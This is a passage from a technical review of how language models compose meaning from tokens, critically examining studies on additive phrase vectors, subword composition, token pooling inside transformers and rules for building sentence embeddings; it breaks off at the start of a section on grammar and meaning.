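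Low prediction error doesn't show that a phrase is safe to compose. A phrase's vector may mostly record which words are in it, and that is as easy to predict for an idiom as for any other phrase. The composed vector for "gravy train" could then be very close to the model's own vector and contain nothing about easy money. The model's own vector might not contain that meaning either, since the phrase had no surrounding text to suggest it.

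But part of the mismatch may come from the measure. In most of the models' vectors, the prediction scores for these phrases rose with phrase length, with correlations as high as 0.45, while the human ratings didn't. This length effect could hide a weak relationship with meaning. The scores did carry some information, because names of people, places and organisations were harder to predict than other phrases in nearly every case, as one would expect.

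### Compound words in newer models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, ran the same test on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They compared BERT's CLS token at layer 12 with the final output of three commercial embedding models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Their composition rules included addition, weighted addition, elementwise multiplication, a small neural network, and ridge regression, which multiplies each word's vector by a separate fitted matrix and adds the results.

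As a baseline, they took the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the distribution of cosines between predictions and targets differed from this baseline. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Addition: cosine | Addition: divergence | Regression: cosine | Regression: divergence |
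|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

Multiplication fails in every model. By cosine alone, addition works best in BERT and worst in OpenAI's model. The divergence reverses this ranking because random compounds in BERT are already very similar. In the three newer models, plain addition does nearly as well as regression on this measure, and weighting the two words differently hardly helps.

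This baseline probably makes addition look better than it is, because sums tend to have higher cosines with unrelated texts, as in the toy example. The baseline pairs also share no words, whereas "bookstore" overlaps with "book" and "store". Nagar and colleagues addressed this overlap in a second experiment, which compared each of 300 combinations of a colour and a noun, such as "red ball", with several alternatives. In the Google and Mistral models, "red-colored ball" came closest, followed by the sum of "red" and "ball", then sentences such as "color of ball is red", and then either word alone. Adding the second word's vector therefore gives a better prediction than using one word alone.

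The newer models also match human judgement somewhat better. People rated how predictable each compound's meaning is, and these ratings correlated with the cosine between the sum and the compound at 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral, compared with −0.11 for BERT. The newer models' correlations are small, and a threshold on the cosine would still let through many compounds whose meanings don't follow from their parts.

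Nagar and colleagues then invented 10,000 compounds, including "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's model, addition predicted their vectors as well as those of real compounds (0.862 against 0.854). They infer that composition comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. That doesn't follow, because training can teach a general rule that also applies to new words, and BERT, which is also a transformer, did much worse. Running the same test on an untrained model would be more informative.

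### Building words from fragments

A token is sometimes a fragment of a word, so we can also ask whether a word's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its fragments. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found 3,432 English words that are single tokens in six models and can also be divided into two shorter tokens. "Limit", for example, can be divided into "li" and "mit". They ran the whole word and each fragment through each model separately, then added the fragments' vectors at every layer.

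They used 2,745 of the words to find the single rotation that best moved the sums onto the whole-word vectors, rather than requiring each sum to equal its word's vector. They then applied this rotation to the sums for the other 687 words and counted how often the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. This avoids the cosine problem, but it tests something weaker than additivity. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so success shows that the sums are arranged like the word vectors, but not that they are in the same place. Their location would matter if a model received a sum in place of the word's vector.

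Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in all six models, but how well it worked varied a lot:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, it worked well from the first layers to the last.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it worked well in early layers and then declined.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it worked moderately well for the initial embeddings and failed almost immediately afterward.

The Llama result changed when Peng and colleagues fed both fragments to the model together and added the resulting hidden states. The sums then matched the whole words well in Llama's middle layers, and the other models improved too. But in a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "mit" can include information from "li". By the middle layers, that hidden state alone may represent "limit", which would mean that attention had combined the fragments and the sum only preserved the result. Testing the second fragment's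 hidden state alone would help show whether this happened. Either way, someone who stored vectors for separately processed fragments could not combine them in Llama by adding and rotating.

The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed the same three patterns, so the differences arise earlier in training. Peng and colleagues suspect the training data, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about it to check.

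Words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot" and "prepared", were easier to predict than roots such as "progress", which is some evidence that the sums reflect meaning. However, "li" and "mit" contribute nothing to the meaning of "limit", so any success with such words must come from something else, perhaps spelling. Peng and colleagues could predict a word's length from the summed vectors far more often than chance.

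A sum can keep useful information even when it doesn't match the vector of the whole word. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell roots from other words using only the sums. The classifier was more than 80 percent accurate in every model, including Llama, compared with about 56 percent for guessing.

### The order of the fragments

Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and "mitad", Spanish for "half", into "mit" and "ad". Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, use this pair to argue against averaging a word's tokens, since both words would get the same vector. This is the earlier objection that averaging ignores order, applied to a single word. The test by Peng and colleagues would rarely expose the problem, because few English words are made of another word's two tokens in reverse order.

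Valois and colleagues propose to keep a word's token vectors as an ordered list, which they call a frame. To compare two words, they match the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

similarity = Σ aⱼ · bⱼ / √(k₁k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tokens and the vectors are scaled to length 1. (They also adjust the dot product for correlations across the vocabulary.) If "ad" and "mit" are at right angles, "admit" and "mitad" have a similarity of 0, whereas their averages have a similarity of 1. Two words that share only their first token out of two would score about 0.5.

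Matching by position has a drawback too, because it misses pieces that two words share in different positions. If a model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", the formula compares "happy" with "un" and finds almost no similarity between "happy" and "unhappy".

The evidence for frames is also limited. Valois and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the words they examined had linearly independent token vectors, meaning that no token's vector was a weighted sum of the others in the word. But three or four random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be linearly independent too. The researchers also found that words resemble the average frame for their concept while random frames don't, but they built each average from those same words.

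The objection applies most directly to the vectors that Valois and colleagues studied, the fixed output vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. As with the duck and the capybara, the objection is weaker for averages of hidden states. A frame avoids the problem because it doesn't pool vectors, but this means it takes up as much space as the original tokens.

### Different kinds of phrase may need different rules

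Adding "red" to "car" makes sense if addition acts like AND, because a red car is red and is a car. A large ant isn't a large thing, though, and a toy gun isn't a gun. Mohr and colleagues therefore define composition separately for each kind of modifier. An encoder f composes phrases of type τ with error at most ε if there is some function Φ for that type such that

‖ f(modifier + noun) − Φ( f(modifier), f(noun) ) ‖ ≤ ε.

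This is distributivity with a different combining function for each type of phrase. Mohr and colleagues tested whether an encoder could find the right paraphrase of a phrase among 4,000 candidates, rather than measuring the error directly. They ran the test before and after training the encoder further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions. The table gives the share of phrases for which the right paraphrase came first.

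| Type | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective: both words apply | red car | 0.332 | 0.403 |
| Subsective: relative to the noun | large ant | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| Relational: an unstated relation | electric car | 0.356 | 0.194 |
| Modal: the noun may not apply | alleged thief | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| Privative: the noun doesn't apply | toy gun | 0.065 | 0.070 |

The extra training helped with the first two types, hurt relational phrases badly, and made little difference to the last two, which linguists call intensional. The overall score stayed at about 0.23. Mohr and colleagues argue that training on synonyms and definitions helps an encoder learn which expressions refer to the same things, but not how an electric car relates to electricity. They see a deeper problem with "toy gun", because a vector close to "gun" will also be close to the vectors of real guns. A single similarity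 score can't keep the phrase near the word "gun" and away from real guns.

Their theory predicts that relational phrases should be harder to compose than intersective ones. However, the encoder did best on relational phrases before the extra training, so the results support the claim about training better than the claim that relational phrases are inherently harder. Some of the test items are also strange. The expected paraphrase of "community cup" was "container owned by local communities", though many people would probably think of a sports trophy. The retrained encoder ranked the expected paraphrase 864th and "city cup" first.

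### From phrases to whole questions

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, applied the additive test to whole questions about British electoral wards, such as whether X is west of Y and borders Y. They compared the vector of the compound question with the sum of the vectors of its two or three simpler questions. Each vector was the average of a question's hidden states at one layer. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and three Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion.

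The cosines were higher for two-part questions than for three-part ones, and lowest and most variable in the Mistral models. Radouane and colleagues give no baseline for unrelated questions, so the cosines alone are weak evidence of composition. The compound question and its parts share the names of the wards and most of their grammar, which could also raise the cosines. A good comparison would be the sum of the vectors for two questions about the same wards but with the wrong relations.

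Their second test is more informative because it concerns answers. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict a question's answer from the question's vector. They then gave the classifier the sum of the simpler questions' vectors and checked whether the probability it assigned to the right answer correlated with the probability it assigned when given the compound question's own vector. For yes-or-no questions, the average correlation across layers was 0.73 to 0.80 in the Qwen models, 0.58 in Llama and 0.05 to 0.23 in the Mistral models.

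High correlations don't necessarily mean that the classifier combined geographical facts. On three-option multiple-choice questions, the correlations in Qwen and Llama were 0.72 to 0.86, but the classifier was right only 35 to 39 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions it was right about 81 percent of the time, but the wording may have helped. Radouane and colleagues generated each question from a true fact or its negation, so a question about whether X is "not bordering" Y always has the answer no. A classifier could learn this without any information about where the wards are.

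The Mistral models' low correlations call for similar caution. Radouane and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which kinds of relation a question mentions, such as distance or direction. The classifiers were almost perfect for Qwen and Llama but only 53 to 58 percent accurate for the Mistral models. The task requires little more than detecting words like "west" and "far", so the low accuracy may reflect a problem with reading the Mistral models' vectors through a simple classifier. If so, the low correlations wouldn't show that these models compose questions differently.

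## What happens when token vectors inside a model are replaced by their average?

A substitution test replaces the token vectors of a word or phrase with a single pooled vector partway through the network, then measures how the model's answers change. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, ran the most direct test of this kind, which they call Constituent-Aware Pooling. They reason that if a model has combined "m", "amm" and "al" into a stable unit for "mammal" by some layer, merging the three vectors at that layer should do little harm.

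### How the method works

The model processes a prompt normally up to a chosen layer. The researchers then group the positions that belong to the same word or the same phrase, using Benepar, a program that divides sentences into grammatical units (constituents), to find the phrases. They replace each group's vectors with one vector, which is the group's mean, its sum, its largest value in each coordinate (max), or the vector of its last token. The remaining layers process the shortened sequence, so a 12-token prompt with one three-token word continues as 10 vectors. The model is not trained on these pooled vectors.

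The prompts come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and each has a one-token answer:

- **Definitions:** the model reads a definition followed by "is called a" and should name the term, such as "dog".
- **Synonyms:** the model reads "happy" followed by "is a synonym of" and should answer "joyful".
- **Categories:** the model reads "cat" followed by "is a type of" and should answer "animal".

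Aljaafari and colleagues tested eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each model only on prompts it had answered correctly without pooling, so pooling could lower accuracy from 100 percent but not raise it.

The experiment also uses only the prompts that each model originally answered correctly, which are few. Llama3-8B answered 25 percent of the definition prompts and 11 percent of the synonym prompts correctly. GPT-2 small answered under 3 percent of the synonym prompts correctly, which leaves about 200. In many of these cases, the model may have only slightly preferred the correct word to another, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. Rewording the prompts slightly would have shown how much a harmless change reduces accuracy.

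### Pooling words at different depths

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama3-8B lost on definitions when the researchers pooled words. Depth is the share of the model's layers that come before the pooling.

| Depth | Mean | Sum | Max | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| 25% | 5.9 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 94.6 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 60.4 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

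Averaging seems to do fairly little harm after the first quarter of the network. But most words in a definition are already single tokens, so pooling removed only about 10 percent of the positions in Llama3-8B and about 3 percent in the GPT-2 and Qwen models. Removing even one position from a 15-token prompt shortens it by nearly 7 percent, so if that length is typical, more than half of the GPT-2 and Qwen prompts had nothing to pool. In that case, the 9 points GPT-2 large lost to averaging at 1% depth would mean a loss of at least 20 percent on the prompts that changed.

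The losses are much larger when the question depends on a single word. Averaging lowered Llama3-8B's score on synonyms by 99.9 points at 1% depth, 83.5 at 25% and 50.6 at 75%. On categories, the score fell by 100.0, 77.0 and 24.4 points at the same depths. The synonym and category prompts lack the other words that, in a definition, can make up for a damaged one.

Pooling may also have changed the model's answers by averaging quotation marks into the words. Aljaafari and colleagues list examples in which the answer for "get" changed from "catch" to "break", and for "hotel" from "building" to "room". Common words like these are probably single tokens, so pooling them alone would do nothing. But the prompts put the word in quotation marks, and merging the word with both marks would shorten a seven-token prompt to five tokens. That is a reduction of 29 percent, close to the 27 percent they report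 for GPT-2 on synonyms. If the method did merge them, two thirds of the average was punctuation, and the test provides little evidence about how words combine.

Last-token pooling is bound to fail near the input because it keeps "al" and deletes "m" and "amm" before any layer has moved their information to the last position. But this can't explain why Llama3-8B still lost 95 points at 25% depth, or why almost every definition prompt failed at 1% depth when so few words needed pooling. On definitions, only the Gemma and Llama models lost more than 90 percent in early layers, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe losses of that size "across models". At 1% depth, GPT-2 large lost 23 points and Qwen-3B lost 15.

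One possible explanation is the special start-of-text marker that normally precedes every prompt in Llama and Gemma. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 split English text in similar ways, yet pooling removed about 7 percent more of the positions in Llama, or roughly one extra position per prompt. If the method merged the marker with the first word, last-token pooling would have deleted the marker. Transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first position, so this deletion could disrupt every prompt at almost any depth. This guess would be easy to check, but until someone does, the Llama figures are weak evidence against using a word's last token.

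### Pooling whole phrases

Phrase-level pooling did far more damage. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the Gemma and Llama results because those models' outputs were unusable. The table shows Qwen-3B's losses on definitions, and its last column is for a version fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary examples of the task.

| Depth | Words, mean | Phrases, mean | Phrases, last token | Phrases, mean, fine-tuned |
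|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.3 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.0 |
| 25% | 8.6 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 74.7 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 62.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The 62-point loss at 100% depth can't come from how the definition's meaning combines, because almost no computation remains. The model computes its prediction from the last position, so pooling there matters mainly if it changes that position's vector. Every definition prompt ends in "is called a". If the parser treats these words as a phrase or part of one, averaging mixes the vector that holds the prediction with its neighbours. Last-token pooling doesn't change this vector and loses only 2.4 points. The same problem probably accounts for part of the loss at 75% depth, where last-token pooling also does much better than averaging.

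The phrases may also be very long. Aljaafari and colleagues checked their parser at the top level of the sentence, where it found 96 percent of the units in a set of movie reviews. At that level, "remaining after all deductions is called a" might have only two units. If the pooling experiment used the same level, it merged entire definitions into one vector, which is a much harsher test than merging a short phrase like "green eggs".

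Fine-tuning reduced the losses, mainly in later layers, although the extra training included no pooled vectors. After thousands of prompts in the same format, the model may already predict the answer at "is" and "called", so averaging those positions with the last one does less harm. The two versions were also tested on different items, because Qwen-3B answered 13 percent of definition prompts correctly before fine-tuning and 32 percent afterward. For words, fine-tuning sometimes did not reduce the loss. Llama3-8B's loss from averaging at 25% depth was 5.9 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 after.

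### Three controls

A pooled vector might fail because it's unlike anything the model normally processes rather than because the model hasn't combined the tokens. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this by running three variants on fine-tuned models. The table shows the accuracy that remained on definitions after word-level pooling at 25% depth, averaged over the four pooling rules.

| Variant | Gemma-2B | Llama3-3B | GPT-2 large |
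|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word pooling | 67.4 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Pooled vector rescaled to the original length | 58.5 | 67.1 | 95.0 |
| Random groups of tokens | 23.8 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
| Pooled vector repeated at every position | 21.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 |

Rescaling the vectors made little difference except in Gemma, where it worsened the results, so their length is not the main problem. The near-identical results for mean and sum in Llama3-8B also suggest this, since those two vectors differ only in length. In skip-gram, that difference in length separated AND from OR, but a transformer rescales its inputs at every layer, which removes most of the difference.

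Random grouping hurt performance much more than grouping by word did. This is good evidence that word boundaries matter, provided that both methods removed about the same number of positions. But averaging unrelated tokens may produce even stranger vectors than averaging pieces of one word, so the result doesn't rule out the worry about unfamiliar vectors, as Aljaafari and colleagues say it does. If anything, the result is mildly encouraging for composition, because merging pieces of a word does less harm than merging arbitrary tokens.

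Repeating the pooled vector did far more damage than using a single copy. This is surprising, because repetition keeps the sequence at its original length, so every later token stays at its usual position, and it should also restore the attention weight that a merged token loses. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models rely on detailed features spread across a word's positions. But a single pooled vector also destroys those details, so their loss can't explain why repeating the vector is worse.

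GPT-2 large's result is especially hard to explain. If more than half of its prompts contained no word to pool, repeating vectors should have left those prompts unchanged and kept accuracy above 50 percent, but accuracy fell to 9.7 percent. The control may have altered more positions than described, and drawing conclusions from it would be unwise until someone repeats it.

### Do models put off combining tokens?

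Aljaafari and colleagues attribute their results to "deferred integration". Training rewards only the prediction at the final layer, so the model can keep information about tokens separate in earlier layers and combine it later. Tokenisers also store common sequences as single tokens, so neighbouring tokens share little information. Pooling token vectors in an early layer therefore destroys details that later layers would use.

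The formal part of the argument uses the data processing inequality. For three layers p < q < r, with R for the hidden states at a layer,

I(Rₚ ; Rᵣ) ≤ I(Rₚ ; R_q),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, a later layer can't contain more information about layer p than an intermediate layer does. This is true, but it holds for any process in which each step uses only the output of the step before. A network that combined every word in its first layer would satisfy it too. In an earlier version of the work, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (2024), the inequality ran in the opposite direction, with more information shared between layers further apart, and the researchers drew the same conclusion from it. So the inequality doesn't support their explanation.

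The fact that pooling hurts less at greater depth doesn't show that the model has formed a unit for the word. By 75% depth, the information needed from "mammal" may already have moved to the position that makes the prediction. Averaging the word's vectors would then be harmless even if the model had never formed such a unit. Deleting the vectors at the same layer would help distinguish the two cases. If deletion hurts predictions no more than averaging does, the model was no longer using those vectors.

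More direct evidence suggests that models combine the pieces of a word early. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally single tokens, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then compared hidden states near the end of the network, at the last piece of the split word and at the intact word. The result depended on the split. "Ad" plus "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts continuations such as "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word.

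To find out where the combining happens, Busigin and Pinter copied the last piece's hidden state from a successful run into a failed one, at one layer at a time, and checked whether the failed run ended up with the successful run's word. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 2 closed 80 percent of the gap for two-piece words. Six-piece words did not reach that level until layer 6. Across twelve models, the combining took place within the first 6 to 30 percent of layers. Attention first carries a small signal from "po" to the position of "or", and the feedforward step then builds the word from that signal and the local token. The feedforward step is nonlinear, so the pieces are not simply added together.

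Llama3-8B's losses from averaging fall from 25 points at 1% depth to 5.9 at 25%, and these results fit that fall better than deferred integration does. However, the results cover only words that also exist as single tokens, and mostly words read in isolation, so models might still combine phrases much later.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied words that have no token of their own. They ran Llama-2-7B on such a word in context and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then prompted the same model to repeat a word, with that state replacing the word's embedding at the first layer's input. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all of the original word's tokens 64 percent of the time. One doubt about Singh's proposal was whether an unmodified first layer could use vectors from deeper in the network, and this result shows that it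 can use at least some of them. But for 23 percent of the words, no layer's state worked, so some words may never get a usable vector of their own.

The experiment also suggests that, once a word has formed, keeping its last vector should work better than averaging its vectors. After the first few layers, the last position may represent the whole word while the earlier ones still represent fragments, and an average mixes the two. Aljaafari and colleagues found the opposite for words in most cases, even in the GPT-2 and Qwen models at 25% depth. However, one study tests whether a model can repeat a word, and the other tests whether it can use the word to answer a question, which is harder. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same words and layers.

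### Are larger models more fragile?

Aljaafari and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to pooling, but their comparisons are mixed. The table shows the points lost to word-level averaging, without fine-tuning, as model size increases within each family.

| Models, smallest to largest | Definitions, 25% depth | Synonyms, 75% depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, large | 2.7, 4.9 | 94.2, 27.6 |
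| Qwen 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 4.2, 4.5, 8.6 | 66.3, 22.2, 69.6 |
| Llama 3B, 8B | 8.1, 5.9 | 39.3, 50.6 |

The claim holds for GPT-2 and Qwen on definitions, but the reverse is true for Llama. On synonyms, GPT-2 large is much more robust than GPT-2 small, and the mid-sized Qwen model is the most robust of the three. Comparisons across families are no clearer. At 25% depth on definitions, Gemma-2B lost 16.2 points, nearly three times as many as Llama3-8B.

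These comparisons are less reliable because each model is scored only on its own correct answers. A larger model usually answers more prompts correctly, and the additional prompts are probably harder, with answers that are easier to disrupt. Scoring all models on the prompts they all answered correctly would remove this problem. Busigin and Pinter found that the way a model encodes position, not its size, determined how many layers it needs to assemble a word. Models with rotary encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

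### Other attempts to merge tokens

Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, tried averaging the embeddings of two neighbouring tokens before the first layer whenever their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The model's output often changed noticeably, and no threshold reliably separated safe merges from harmful ones. They report no figures for this attempt, and they replaced averaging with a small trained network that produces the merged vector. Similarity was probably the wrong test, because two tokens such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" can have similar embeddings, but their average doesn't show which came first.

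Kaplan and colleagues tested averaging at the input. They gave Llama-2-7B new vocabulary entries for words it normally splits into several tokens. Each entry's vector was either the average of the word's token vectors or the last token's hidden state, taken from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word and mapped back to the space of token embeddings. The table gives the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

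| Text | Original model | Average of token vectors | Last token's hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.522 | 0.473 | 0.519 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.211 | 0.532 |

Using the hidden states shortened the input by 10.5 to 14.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging was clearly worse, and it failed badly in Arabic. Kaplan and colleagues did train small correction matrices for the new entries, but they left the rest of the model unchanged. They also excluded words that the model could never repeat. The new entries served as possible outputs as well as inputs, so averaging may have done worse partly because of how it affected the outputs. Still, this is the best available evidence that a model can use one vector for a word if its own early layers have combined the word's tokens.

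Research on images supports the finding that averaging is safer in later layers. *Token Fusion* (2023) measures how close each layer of a vision transformer is to linear, because a linear layer preserves averages. Across 50,000 images, the early layers were the least linear and the last ones were almost perfectly linear. The method therefore keeps one token from each merged group in early layers and switches to averaging later. Keeping one token early works for images because neighbouring patches are often nearly the same. Word pieces such as "Po" and "or" differ, so deleting either one near the input loses part of the word.

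## Which rule turns token vectors into a sentence vector?

Kaplan and colleagues got good results by keeping the vector of a word's last token, while Aljaafari and colleagues usually did better by averaging the word's token vectors. The same choice arises for a sentence, which has more tokens and often ends in a full stop that means little by itself.

### The rules in use

In a sentence of n tokens, hᵢ is the hidden state at token i. For example, a model's hidden states for the four words of "The dog chased cats" might be (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 6).

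| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ hᵢ | (2, 3) |
| Last token | hₙ | (2, 6) |
| Max | the largest value in each coordinate | (4, 6) |
| Concatenation of the last N | [hₙ₋ₙ₊₁ ; … ; hₙ] with N in place of the first subtracted n; here N = 2 | (2, 2, 2, 6) |

Concatenation joins the vectors at positions n − N + 1 through n end to end, which keeps their order but gives the result N times as many dimensions as one token vector. Summing is also common and gives (8, 12), which points in the same direction as the mean.

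Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derive upper limits on how often a small change in a text can move its pooled vector by more than a set distance. Compared with the limit for the last token, the limit for a 100-token text is a tenth as high for the mean and ten times as high for the sum. The sum's limit is 100 times the mean's only because the sum vector is 100 times as long as the mean vector.

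A more elaborate rule gives common words less weight. Arora, Liang and Ma proposed it in 2017 for fixed word vectors, in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*. If p(w) is the share of all text made up by the word w, and a is a small constant such as 0.001, the first step is

v = (1/n) Σ a / (a + p(wᵢ)) × hᵢ.

The second step takes many sentence vectors, finds the one direction u (of length 1) that accounts for most of them, and removes it:

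v′ = v − (u · v) u.

Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of all text, and "dog", "chased" and "cats" make up 0.01, 0.001 and 0.005 percent. Their weights are 0.02, 0.91, 0.99 and 0.95, and v is (0.99, 2.83). "The" now contributes only 2 percent of the first number, down from half in the plain mean. If u is (1, 0), the second step changes v to (0, 2.83). This step addresses the problem from the phrase experiments, where a large component shared by all texts made unrelated vectors look alike.

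All of these averages lose word order, and they also lose how spread out the token vectors were. A text with token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same mean as one with (1, 0) twice. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this loss with

(1 − distance between means) × distance between spreads,

where both distances run from 0 to 1. The score is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an embedding model that developers trained from BERT. Hara and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly the token vectors of each text cluster in the trained model, which leaves little spread to lose. One of the eight embedding models they tested did worse than the model it came from, so training doesn't guarantee the improvement. Where it does occur, averaging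 probably works because attention has already mixed the sentence into every token's vector.

### Position matters in a left-to-right model

BERT is bidirectional, so each hidden state can include information from the whole sentence. In a left-to-right model, the state at "dog" contains nothing from the later words "chased cats". The table shows how much each word contributes to the last state and to the mean of all four states in a hypothetical single layer where each position averages its own word and all earlier words equally.

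| Word | Share of last state | Share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| chased | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| cats | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Real attention is less even, but the first word can always affect every state, while the last word can affect only one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives an extreme case, with 5,030 pairs of texts that differ only in ending with "Yes" or "No". The two texts in a pair share every hidden state except the last, so the difference between their means equals the difference between their last states divided by the number of tokens. In a 400-token passage, a final word that reversed the meaning would move the mean only 1/400 as far as it moved the last state.

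Keeping only the last state has its own problem, because that one vector must hold everything. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves that a change to one token can move the last state by at most a constant times that token's weight. The weights of all the tokens sum to one, so the average weight is smaller in a longer text. The paper also reports that similarity judgments based on last-token vectors get much worse as texts get longer. The proof doesn't favour the mean, though, because the same argument applies to the mean, with weights that also sum to one but with more of the total on early tokens.

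The last state is also trained to predict the next token rather than to summarise the text. Training pulls it toward the output vector of the correct next token and pushes it away from those of other tokens. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger that reaches "the CEO said the deal was" and one about an operation that reaches "the surgeon said the procedure was". "Done" is a likely next word in both, so the last states may be similar although the sentences are about different things.

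Two tricks that leave the model unchanged support these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 14 tasks that use sentence vectors for searching, grouping, classifying and judging similarity, with scores out of 100. The first is to prompt the model to express the sentence in one word, so that predicting the next token requires a summary. This raised the last-token score from 33.1 to 43.6 in Llama-2-7B and from 23.9 to 41.8 in Qwen3-8B. The second is to give the model the sentence twice and average only the hidden states from the second copy, each of which can draw on the whole sentence. This scored 46.5 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 33.1 for an ordinary average of hidden states, although the two averages came from different layers.

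### Detecting a concept from different positions

Researchers often use a pooled vector to detect whether a text has some property. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three ways of doing this in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how often a detector scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the last-token result and how much it changed under the two alternatives.

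| Property and model | Last token | Mean | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| True answer, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| True answer, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Positive review, Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Positive review, Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Positive review, Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

The mean did slightly worse on truth and slightly better on sentiment, though the sentiment gains weren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This makes sense because praise and complaints occur throughout a review, while an answer may become false only at its last word. The third column is a less fair comparison because Sadeghi and Becker fitted that detector to last tokens and then applied it to every token. It may have failed because the vectors at other positions look different,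 rather than because they contain less information.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 distinct rules on 17 concepts in three models and found a small advantage for averaging. A two-level average scored 0.780 and the last token 0.764. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the gap ranged from 0.042 to 0.113. Since the overall gap was only 0.016, the last token must have done about as well as the average, or better, on the other eleven. Most of the passages were cut to 300 to 500 tokens, so many probably ended mid-sentence. This would put the last token at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have with a complete answer or review.

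Frequency weighting was one of the three worst rules in PoolBench, along with taking the first token, whose state can't depend on the rest of the passage. Several of the concepts, such as hedging and negation, depend on common words like "may" and "not", which frequency weighting nearly removes. The weighting may also be a poor fit for hidden states in general, because the state at a common word can contain information from the rare words before it.

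The best rule also varies within a single subject. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and max pooling worked best for social and governance topics. The pooling rule may also matter less than the method for turning pooled vectors into a detector. Agarwal found that the choice of method changed the score by 0.15, about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token.

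### Grammar and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared averaging token vectors with concatenating them in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. Their similarity score is 1 if the sentences and their partners have the same nearest neighbours, and 0 if their neighbours are unrelated.

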